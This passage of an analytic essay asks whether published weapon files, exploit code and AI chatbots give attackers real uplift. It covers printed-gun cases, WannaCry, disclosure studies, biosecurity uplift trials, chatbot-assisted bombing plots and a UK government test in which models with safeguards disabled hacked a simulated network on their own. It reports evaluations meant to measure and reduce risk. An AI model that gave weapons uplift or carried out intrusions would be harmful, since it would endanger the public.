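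They attribute the rise partly to more reliable designs, although police had also begun to publicise such cases more often. The most popular new design is the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon. The letters stand for an obscene dismissal of gun control, which reflects its designer's politics, according to The Conversation's *Gun control is dead, and we killed it*. The designer avoided every component that European law regulates and wrote detailed instructions for people outside the United States. *Printing Terror* found this gun or a variant in at least 15 of the 23 cases in which far-right extremists had clearly tried to make or obtain a printed firearm.

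By 2020, gun files had been freely available for seven years, with very little known crime. This was weak evidence that such files were harmless, because the designs used in those years were mainly bad. The same problem affects any attack record that begins with a faulty text, including the *Cookbook*'s.

A printable file also leaves its user less to do than a recipe does, because the printer shapes the parts and so replaces some of a gunsmith's skill. Hobbyists, most of them law-abiding, answer beginners' questions online, whereas the jihadist forum's bomb-making course lasted only a month. Users must still do some work by hand, and they can fail at it. Daniel Harris, a British extremist whose videos the 2022 Buffalo supermarket gunman had praised, never managed to make anything resembling a firearm.

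### Strict and loose gun laws

The counts by Schaufelbühl and colleagues only partly support the idea that people print guns because they cannot buy them, which would make printed guns more common where gun laws are strict. The United States had the most cases, 70, but Canada and Australia, where guns are harder to buy, had more per 100,000 inhabitants (0.10 and 0.06, compared with 0.02). Britain's laws are among the strictest in the world, yet its 10 cases come to less than 0.02 per 100,000, and most European countries had fewer than 0.01.

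These rates depend heavily on what police publish and what the law forbids. Britain had 9 of the 35 far-right cases in *Printing Terror*, more than any other country, but 3 of those 9 involved only digital files. British prosecutors can treat possessing such files as a terrorist offence, while American hobbyists can usually own them legally.

The kinds of gun people made suggest that they used the published files to get around whatever the law made hard to buy. American law regulates only one main component of most guns, and Americans mostly printed that component and bought the rest. In Europe and Australia, where more components are regulated, makers mostly chose designs like the FGC-9 that need no regulated components. Knowledge made it easier to get around limits on materials, as it does for someone who can build a virus from its genetic sequence.

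Myanmar is probably the clearest case in which printed guns made up for a shortage of weapons. Opponents of the junta that seized power in 2021 wanted to fight but had few guns, and they used FGC-9s to ambush soldiers. *Printing Terror* describes the FGC-9 as an essential part of the resistance because it was cheap and fairly easy to make. Without the published files, some of these fighters would have had to use cruder homemade guns or wait to capture better ones.

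### Many seizures and few shootings

In 164 of the 186 cases that Schaufelbühl and colleagues collected, police seized guns, parts or equipment, and no shooting was reported. Only eight cases involved a shot, including accidents as well as attacks. The researchers suggest that either people seldom used printed guns or the authorities seldom publicised their use. *Daring AM*, a column in the trade press, counted at least 342 arrests worldwide between 2013 and mid-2024, including 142 in 2023.

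The American figures are much larger but less specific. Police recovered about 1,600 privately made guns in connection with crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026). The Justice Department report behind these numbers gave no separate count of printed guns. Many home-made guns were built from kits, so the rise does not measure the effect of the published files. By October 2025, police departments across the country were reporting a surge in printed guns at crime scenes, according to *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2025).

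Among the 35 far-right cases, 19 involved a violent plot, and in 13 of those the only guns the plotters planned to use were printed. Some had no easy alternative. Ryan Scott Bradford, an American who called online for the mass murder of Jews, printed guns because he could not legally own one after a burglary conviction. But in at least six of the 23 cases with a clear attempt to get a printed gun, the person already had ordinary guns. *Buy It, Steal It, Print It*, Pauwels and Herbach's study of 118 cases in which European right-wing extremists acquired firearms between 2019 and 2024, found that the extremists also bought guns on the black market, owned them legally, or stole them from soldiers and police.

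Jihadists have also shown interest in printed weapons. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, described two cases from the autumn of 2025, but found that such groups were still experimenting with printed weapons or using them to supplement other arms.

### The attack in Halle

On 9 October 2019 Stephan Balliet tried to force his way into the synagogue in Halle, Germany, where 51 people were observing Yom Kippur, but the door held. He shot dead a woman walking past and then a man in a kebab restaurant.

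Balliet built most of his guns himself, mainly from metal and wood. He printed some parts, but investigators said these were not essential, according to HSToday. News reports that described this as an attack with printed guns were largely wrong. 3D Printing Industry consulted researchers at King's College London who had seen the attacker's documents and video, and reported that he had not used a printed gun in the murders. Schaufelbühl and colleagues also concluded that the early reports were untrue.

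Balliet also had a factory-made gun, but he wanted to prove that improvised weapons worked. His homemade guns jammed repeatedly, and at least one person survived as a result. During his livestream, he said he had managed to prove "how absurd improvised weapons are", the Press Herald reported. According to GNET, other extremists saw the attack as a failure. A better gun would very probably have let him kill more people, so his faith in homemade weapons seems to have saved lives, as a faulty bomb recipe can.

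### The killing of Brian Thompson

*Printing Terror* (2024) reported that nobody had yet carried out the high-profile assassination feared since the Liberator. Later that year, on 4 December, Luigi Mangione shot and killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, outside a hotel in Manhattan. In August 2026 Mangione pleaded guilty to federal stalking charges over the killing and told the court that he had made a gun using a 3D printer (Altoona Mirror, *Mangione pleads guilty to stalking in UnitedHealthcare CEO killing*, 2026). A federal judge is due to sentence him on 18 December, and he still faces a state prosecution (Miller, *Luigi Mangione returns to court this month*, 2026).

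His confession makes the use of a printed weapon much clearer than in Halle. It is less clear whether the printing mattered. Mangione had no known criminal record, so he could probably have bought a gun legally, and a gun from a shop would have been at least as deadly. A homemade gun had the advantage of leaving no record of sale. That might have helped him hide, but five days later somebody in a Pennsylvania McDonald's recognised him from police photographs.

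The secrecy of a printed gun could matter more to someone who would otherwise give up. Anders Behring Breivik and the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 both worried that buying guns would alert the police, but bought them anyway. A more nervous plotter might attack only if he could print a gun, but such a person would be hard to identify afterwards.

### Why a copied exploit needs so little skill

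An *exploit* is a program or a set of commands that uses a flaw in software to make a computer do something its owner does not want, such as giving a stranger control of it. An expert may need months to find a flaw and write a reliable exploit, but anyone who has the exploit can copy it in seconds for free, and the copy works as well as the original.

In the first section's wedding cake comparison, a published exploit is closer to a finished cake than to a recipe. The author's skill is already in the code, so the user doesn't have to acquire it. There is almost no materials barrier, because he needs only a computer and an Internet connection. The execution barrier remains, because he has to find computers with the flaw, avoid detection and, if he wants money, collect it without revealing who he is. Some published code only demonstrates that a flaw is real, and a criminal has to do more work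 before he can use it.

### WannaCry

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, discovered a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and wrote an exploit for it called EternalBlue. It reportedly used the exploit for more than five years without telling Microsoft. Then somebody stole it along with other NSA tools. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, reportedly after the NSA had warned it about the flaw. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit online.

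Four weeks later, on 12 May, a program called WannaCry began to spread around the world. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom, and it used EternalBlue to pass between computers without anyone having to click on anything. Within days it had hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the trusts that run the National Health Service's hospitals and other services. A British security researcher halted most of the spread on the first day, when he registered a web address he had found in its code. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

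Earlier versions of WannaCry show what the published exploit added. The security company Symantec reported in May 2017 that attackers had already used the program in February, March and April. Those versions were almost identical to the May version except in how they spread, and they reached only a small number of organisations. The attackers already had the motive, the ransom program and the ability to run the operation, but the program became a worldwide emergency only after they added the stolen exploit.

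This is the strongest example of counterfactual use among the precedents. It also fits the multiplying model, since the attackers had everything else they needed and a published tool greatly increased the harm they did. In June 2017 another program, NotPetya, used the same exploit and caused damage that the White House put at $10 billion. Western governments blamed Russia for NotPetya. It is weaker evidence because it had other ways of spreading and might have done great damage without EternalBlue.

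Both attacks apparently came from state hackers, so they don't show what an amateur can do with a published exploit. But even these hackers gained a great deal from somebody else's work, which is evidence against the sceptics' argument that capable attackers already know enough.

### Whether publication leads to attacks more generally

In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang measured attacks on decoy computers. Attacks jumped when a company announced a patch for a previously secret flaw, then declined. A patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. The jump probably occurred because attackers learned of the flaw from the announcement before many owners had fixed it.

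Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used security records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that criminals had exploited before anybody disclosed them. Attackers had used these flaws in secret for an average of 312 days, and after disclosure the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, depending on the flaw. An advantage of the design is that it compares each flaw with itself at an earlier date. But it covers the disclosure of flaws, not the release of exploit code in particular, and attackers were already interested in all 18.

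Two American companies, Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, examined more than 90,000 recorded software flaws in *Prioritization to Prediction* (2018). They found that attackers were seven times as likely to exploit a flaw if exploit code for it existed.

Some of that gap would exist even if publication had no effect, because researchers and criminals are both drawn to flaws in popular software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers exploit 10 per cent of 1,000 flaws in popular programs and 1 per cent of 9,000 flaws in obscure ones, whether or not anyone publishes code. If researchers publish code for half of the flaws in popular programs and 5 per cent of those in obscure ones, attackers will exploit 5.7 per cent of the flaws with published code and 1.5 per cent of those without, an almost fourfold difference that the code did not cause. Researchers also sometimes publish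 code because attacks have already begun.

The sevenfold figure therefore probably overstates the effect. But the rise after disclosure in the other two studies and the history of WannaCry make it hard to believe that there is no effect.

### Twice as many flaws

Most published software flaws never lead to a known attack. The industry recorded 48,196 flaws in 2025, according to Cisco Talos' *Patch, Track, Repeat*. CyberScoop reported that attackers had exploited 422 of them, or about 1 per cent, by the end of the year. The security company VulnCheck (2026) knew of exploits for 10,480 of the 2025 flaws, so attackers had used at most about 4 per cent of the flaws with a known exploit. Much of the new exploit code came from AI systems and did not work.

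The number of recorded flaws then more than doubled. Clubic reported in November 2026, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, that the year's total had passed 100,000 by the middle of that month. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 per cent.

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) compares the number of flaws first seen in attacks during a period with the number published in the same period. The ratio was 1.4 per cent for the first half of 2026, based on 495 exploited flaws, and 1.9 per cent for the first half of 2025. At a constant ratio, twice as many published flaws would mean twice as many exploited flaws. The actual increase was probably smaller, because the ratio fell.

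For the whole of 2025, VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of those known to be exploited, or 1.8 per cent of the number recorded that year. Applied to 100,000 flaws, the possible outcomes are:

| Share exploited | Exploited flaws per 100,000 | Compared with 884 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8%, as in 2025 | about 1,800 | twice as many |
| 1.4%, as in 2026 | about 1,400 | about 60% more |

More than half of the 884 were flaws from earlier years that attackers had only recently been seen using. Some of the flaws published in 2026 will probably also turn up in attacks later.

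The sceptics are right that around 99 per cent of published flaws go unused, as most copies of the *Cookbook* did. Many of the flaws are in programs that hardly anyone runs, or give an intruder nothing he wants. Attackers also need only a few reliable exploits, so the percentage is a poor measure of harm. EternalBlue, which exploited one of the thousands of flaws recorded in 2017, was enough for WannaCry.

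Other measures have risen faster. Rapid7 (2026), which sells security products, found that the number of newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed attacks rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. But attackers have so far been no more likely to use flaws found by AI systems than other flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 1,061 flaws found by AI systems, of which attackers had used 14, or 1.3 per cent. None of these figures separates attacks carried out by people from those in which an AI system itself broke in.

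### The defenders' case for publishing

Security researchers who publish flaws argue that secrecy mostly protects the attackers who already know about them. The 312 days in Bilge and Dumitraş's study support this, since the owners of the affected computers could not defend against flaws they had never heard of. Ransomware attacks also support it. According to VulnCheck, more than half of the 2025 flaws linked to ransomware first became known because criminals were already using them, and about a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. In those cases the criminals had written the code themselves or got it privately.

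Publication also puts pressure on software companies to repair flaws. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. Many researchers now tell the company first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days, which gives the company time to respond and a reason to hurry. Defenders can also run working exploit code against their own systems to check whether a repair has worked and to learn to recognise an attack.

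EternalBlue can support arguments both for and against disclosure. If the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, Microsoft could have patched it years earlier, and far fewer computers would have been exposed in 2017. But a patch was already available when the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, so Microsoft did not need the code. Publication mainly helped people attack computers that had not yet been patched. The case for disclosing that a flaw exists is therefore much stronger than the case for publishing a working exploit with it.

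The faster owners act, the more the benefit outweighs the harm. A company can write one repair and send it to millions of computers. Some install it overnight, but a hospital with old equipment may take months. Too much published material can also slow defenders down. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck complained that many defenders were spending time on flaws and unproven exploits that did not deserve it.

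No patch can protect people from bullets. The closest equivalent for printed guns is a law that New York adopted in May 2026, which could require new 3D printers to detect gun parts and block their printing. The requirement will not start before 2029, and the state can delay it if experts decide the technology is not ready. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that his group supports the law but that "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter the designs or print them elsewhere.

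## Whether an AI system differs from a manual

Readers of the *Cookbook* got only written instructions, whereas the people who spread WannaCry got working code. An AI system has something in common with both, because it can explain a method in conversation and, when the method involves software, carry it out.

### The comparison with the Cookbook

People who equate AI help with *The Anarchist Cookbook* argue that a chatbot repeats what anyone could already look up, and that it will not enable someone to build a weapon if a book could not. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument in a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that studies had found a language model no more useful than a search engine or a library to someone trying to make a weapon, and that building a chemical or biological weapon is much harder than getting instructions for one.

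In one such study, RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with the Internet alone and others with a language model as well. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites RAND's work, the US biotechnology commission's finding and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* for the view that, as of late 2024, AI did not meaningfully add to the risk from existing sources.

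That conclusion was about the models of 2023 and 2024. The comparison with the *Cookbook* is a stronger claim, because it implies that even a far better model would be just another text.

### What a book cannot do

An AI system can compare sources and pick one at the user's level, which a manual cannot do. The three men in Ohio who downloaded bomb-making material could not tell which of it suited a beginner. Help with that choice lowers the explicit part of the knowledge barrier. It probably matters most to people who do not know where to start, the group Stenersen thought jihadist forums helped most.

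A book also can't correct itself. The gaps that the FBI's examiners found in Powell's recipes in 1971 were still there when the two-millionth copy sold. A chatbot can fill a gap from another source, but it makes its own mistakes, and a beginner may not be able to tell which answers are wrong.

The third difference is that a chatbot can answer questions while the work is going on. It resembles the patient remote teacher whom Stenersen worried about, but it remains available after ten lessons. It can look at a photograph and suggest what went wrong, so it can address the tacit part of the knowledge barrier better than any manual. The user still has to practise, and Kenney's point that practice attracts attention still applies. But a pupil who needs three attempts instead of ten gives the neighbours fewer chances to notice, so good teaching can also lower the execution barrier a little. *From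 Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) argued that conversational systems could in this way shorten the path from wanting to attack to having a feasible plan.

In software, an AI system can also do the work itself, so its user needs to learn very little and avoids many hours of labour that used to be part of the execution barrier.

Asking a chatbot can also make an attack harder, because an AI company can refuse a request, close an account or call the police, whereas reading a manual at home alerts nobody. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), major developers released some recent models with stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. These protections are much weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

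### Attackers who consulted chatbots

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and the sheriff said it was the first case he knew of on American soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said the answers contained information already public on the internet, along with warnings against harmful use.

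It is well documented that Livelsberger used an AI system, but not that it helped him do anything he couldn't have done without it. He had spent most of his adult life in the army and could have found the same facts with a search engine. The device also did little damage beyond the truck, so whatever he learned did not make him an effective bomber.

The car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 was much more powerful. It killed the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injured four other people. Federal investigators said Bartkus had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Prosecutors charged Daniel Park, a Washington state man who shared Bartkus's belief that people should not have children, with supplying him with large amounts of a chemical. According to the charges, Park had stayed at Bartkus's house and the two had experimented together there.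 Park died in custody before trial, so none of these claims was tested in court.

If the charges were accurate, Bartkus had a human partner, a source of materials and time to practise, as well as a chatbot. Any one of these could have been the reason he succeeded, and the investigators did not say that he would have failed without the chatbot.

In November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort in New Delhi and killed more than a dozen people. Tech Against Terrorism, a group that monitors extremists online, found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand, according to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026). Indian police had arrested several doctors in the same investigation. People with their education could probably have found and understood the published sources without a chatbot, though it may have saved them time.

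In the best-known case of 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar carried out a mass shooting in February at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) describes several lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT's role. Somebody who already has a gun needs little technical instruction, so the case is more relevant to whether a company should notice and report a dangerous user than to the knowledge barrier.

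Such cases are becoming more common. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, counted at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) opens with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal that August on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with the help of AI. The count alone is weak evidence of uplift. More than a billion people use AI systems, so one would expect many plotters to use them too, just as many earlier plotters used search engines.

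Chat histories could eventually provide better evidence than the manuals in the *Cookbook* cases. They record what a plotter asked, when he asked it and what he did next, and people usually ask about things they do not know. If investigators published these histories, researchers could look for plotters who were stuck until a chatbot helped them, though they would still have to judge whether an ordinary search would have helped as much.

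### Boko Haram's motorcycles

A group that controls territory can use a teacher more freely than a man in a rented flat can. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, about their use of AI. They told her that the fighters "use it a lot". ICCT adds that the fighters used chatbots to make their explosive devices more powerful and to improve their tactics. Jihadist organisations have also given regional affiliates training and guidelines on AI.

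This is some of the strongest evidence that militants find AI systems useful. The interviewees had been in Boko Haram, and its fighters kept returning to the chatbots. However, former members may exaggerate, and the group made effective bombs for more than a decade before it had chatbots.

One of their stories also shows the limits. According to The Decoder, a faction of the movement wanted to cross trenches on motorcycles and used AI to copy a jump from a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. They had motorcycles, instructions and nerve, and no police nearby to interrupt them, but most lacked the practised skill that Kenney would have called *mētis*.

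### Trials on paper

Researchers can avoid the problem of counterfactual use by running a controlled trial. They give an AI system to some beginners, chosen at random, and only the Internet to the rest, then compare the results. None of the studies of real plots includes this comparison.

Anthropic ran a small trial of this kind before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the Internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 per cent. The groups were so small that each average had a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

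*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), a larger study, had a stronger result. It compared novices who could use several language models with novices who had only the Internet, on eight sets of written or computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts who had used the Internet on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available.

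This is hard to reconcile with RAND's 2024 finding. The tasks were different, but the models had also improved a great deal. If a chatbot only repeated what is already on the Internet, a novice with both should do about as well as a novice with the Internet alone.

### A trial at the laboratory bench

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, with hardly any laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the Internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 the Internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests. For eight weeks from June 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory on five harmless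 tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and in how to use a language model.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is consistent with AI having cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few successes would have only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

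The partial results favoured AI. At keeping cells alive, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached each of 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

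The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not have a huge effect on beginners' lab work, but it does little to rule out a moderate one. In a summary for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial and whose epidemic model appears in the first section, described signs that the models helped at individual steps.

The trial also left out much of what an attacker has to do. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, and they did not have to hide their work. The trial measured the knowledge barrier while the researchers kept the other two barriers low.

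### Why the results on paper and at the bench differ

The models looked much stronger in written tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a study in which a language model outperformed 94 per cent of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology procedures, partly by using knowledge that virologists consider rare.

But experts write the questions in such tests, and they use expert vocabulary. A beginner at a lab bench may not know that anything has gone wrong, let alone how to describe it, and has more trouble spotting a bad answer. In the Boston trial, the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and supplies. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right things.

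Some of the skill is also easier to show than to describe. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Forty per cent of the people who had AI never sent it a picture, although a picture might have given it more information than their descriptions did.

Even on written tasks, people did not get the most out of the models. Zhang found that the models often scored higher alone than the novices using them. An AI system that prompted users with the right question, or used a camera to guide them, could close part of that gap without any added knowledge of biology.

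### How quickly the results age

The trial in Boston ended in August 2025, and several generations of models have appeared since. At least one of the weaknesses it exposed may already be gone. The mid-2025 models failed their users on a task much like designing DNA fragments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments and at laboratory-automation tasks. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result to estimate the worst that the best models could do.

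A laboratory trial takes many months to plan, run and publish, so its results will nearly always describe models that the public has stopped using. People are also getting better at using AI. These changes weaken reassuring results more than alarming ones, because later models are unlikely to be less helpful than earlier ones unless their developers restrict them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports predictions by experts in the field and people with a strong forecasting record. On average, they had expected 12 per cent of the Internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, overestimating both the beginners and the models. They thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

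That forecast lies between those of the multiplying model, in which the risk would rise fivefold, and the scarcest-input model, in which it might not rise at all. But it also fits a pure multiplying model in which beginners account for only part of the risk. If beginners made up a quarter of the risk, and that part grew fivefold while the rest stayed the same, the total would double (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2).

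### RAND's argument about tacit knowledge

In 2025, a year after its reassuring study, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper with nearly the opposite message. In it, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that safety assessments had been too optimistic because they assumed that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge.

Brent and McKelvey thought that a patient writer could put into words much of what people call tacit knowledge. Their examples included Breivik, the self-taught Oslo bomber, and scientists' efforts to document in detail how they construct viruses. They then listed the elements of success in such a project and tested three models released in 2024. They concluded that the models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

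The Boston trial gives them some support. Specialists had considered keeping cells alive a skill learned from a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners managed it with only the Internet. But about 94 per cent of the participants did not complete the core tasks, which suggests that words are not enough, at least within eight weeks.

Breivik is a weak example for biology because he made explosives, and Aum's chemists succeeded where its biologists failed. He was also chosen as an example after he had succeeded. The bombers in Brussels and at Parsons Green had instructions too, and their devices failed. In the test of the models, Brent and McKelvey judged whether the guidance was accurate, but nobody tried to follow it in a laboratory. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect many users to fail there.

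The argument that words are enough also creates a difficulty for people who worry about AI. If it is right, and most of the words were public before 2023, a lack of knowledge becomes a worse explanation for the scarcity of biological attacks. Sceptics could then say that materials, execution or motive must have been the obstacle all along. The best answer is that the words were scattered through thousands of papers, protocols and videos, and hardly anyone without training could have found and assembled them. Morland needed most of a year to assemble just one idea, the principle of the hydrogen bomb, from open sources. An AI system could make a large difference by assembling such information in minutes, even without secret information.

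### When the system does the hacking itself

Cyberattacks require no manual work, so what a model can do in a test is closer to what it could do for an attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with a security firm for five months to build a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it had no planted weakness for the models to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

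AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168, while the fastest took little more than five hours and cost about $50. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its test networks.

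The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, and no security team was watching the network. A mistake in the setup also gave them a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly warns that the result does not mean anyone with the public version could break into a real company.

An AI model that can find new flaws and write exploits for them on request does something no manual can. The published exploit EternalBlue lost much of its value once owners installed Microsoft's patch, whereas such a model does not depend on one flaw. Its user still needs enough skill to choose a target and profit from the break-in, but almost no technical knowledge.

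Real attacks had lagged behind such tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted in September that software companies were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The quiet summer was therefore not proof that hackers gained nothing from AI.

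According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The weaknesses were familiar, the tools offered nothing that a typical attacker could not already get, and the agency did not say that the attackers had learned anything new. On this account, AI mostly lowered the execution barrier by doing work that attackers already understood but had lacked the time or money to do as often. The argument from history treats an AI system as a source of knowledge, so it does not cover this effect.

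### Moonshot's attempt to withhold knowledge

A developer can try to leave some dangerous knowledge out of an AI system. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro because it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported the decision amid growing fears of AI-powered hacking.

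Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, which allows an unusually direct test of withholding. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the full version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

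The likely reason is that breaking software and writing it require much the same understanding. A model that is very good at programming can work out much about attacks that it was never taught, as the young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment worked out a bomb design from open literature. Removing facts might do more in biology, where results like those in the H5N1 papers come from experiments as well as reasoning, but Moonshot's numbers are not enough to establish this.

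Withholding by one company also achieves less when other companies do not do the same. Moonshot reported that an open model from its rival DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Keeping the strongest models closed delays the spread of their abilities, but perhaps not for long. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months, and its later tests showed a narrower gap. But it cautioned that open models might not repeat the larger jumps in hacking ability that closed models made in 2026.
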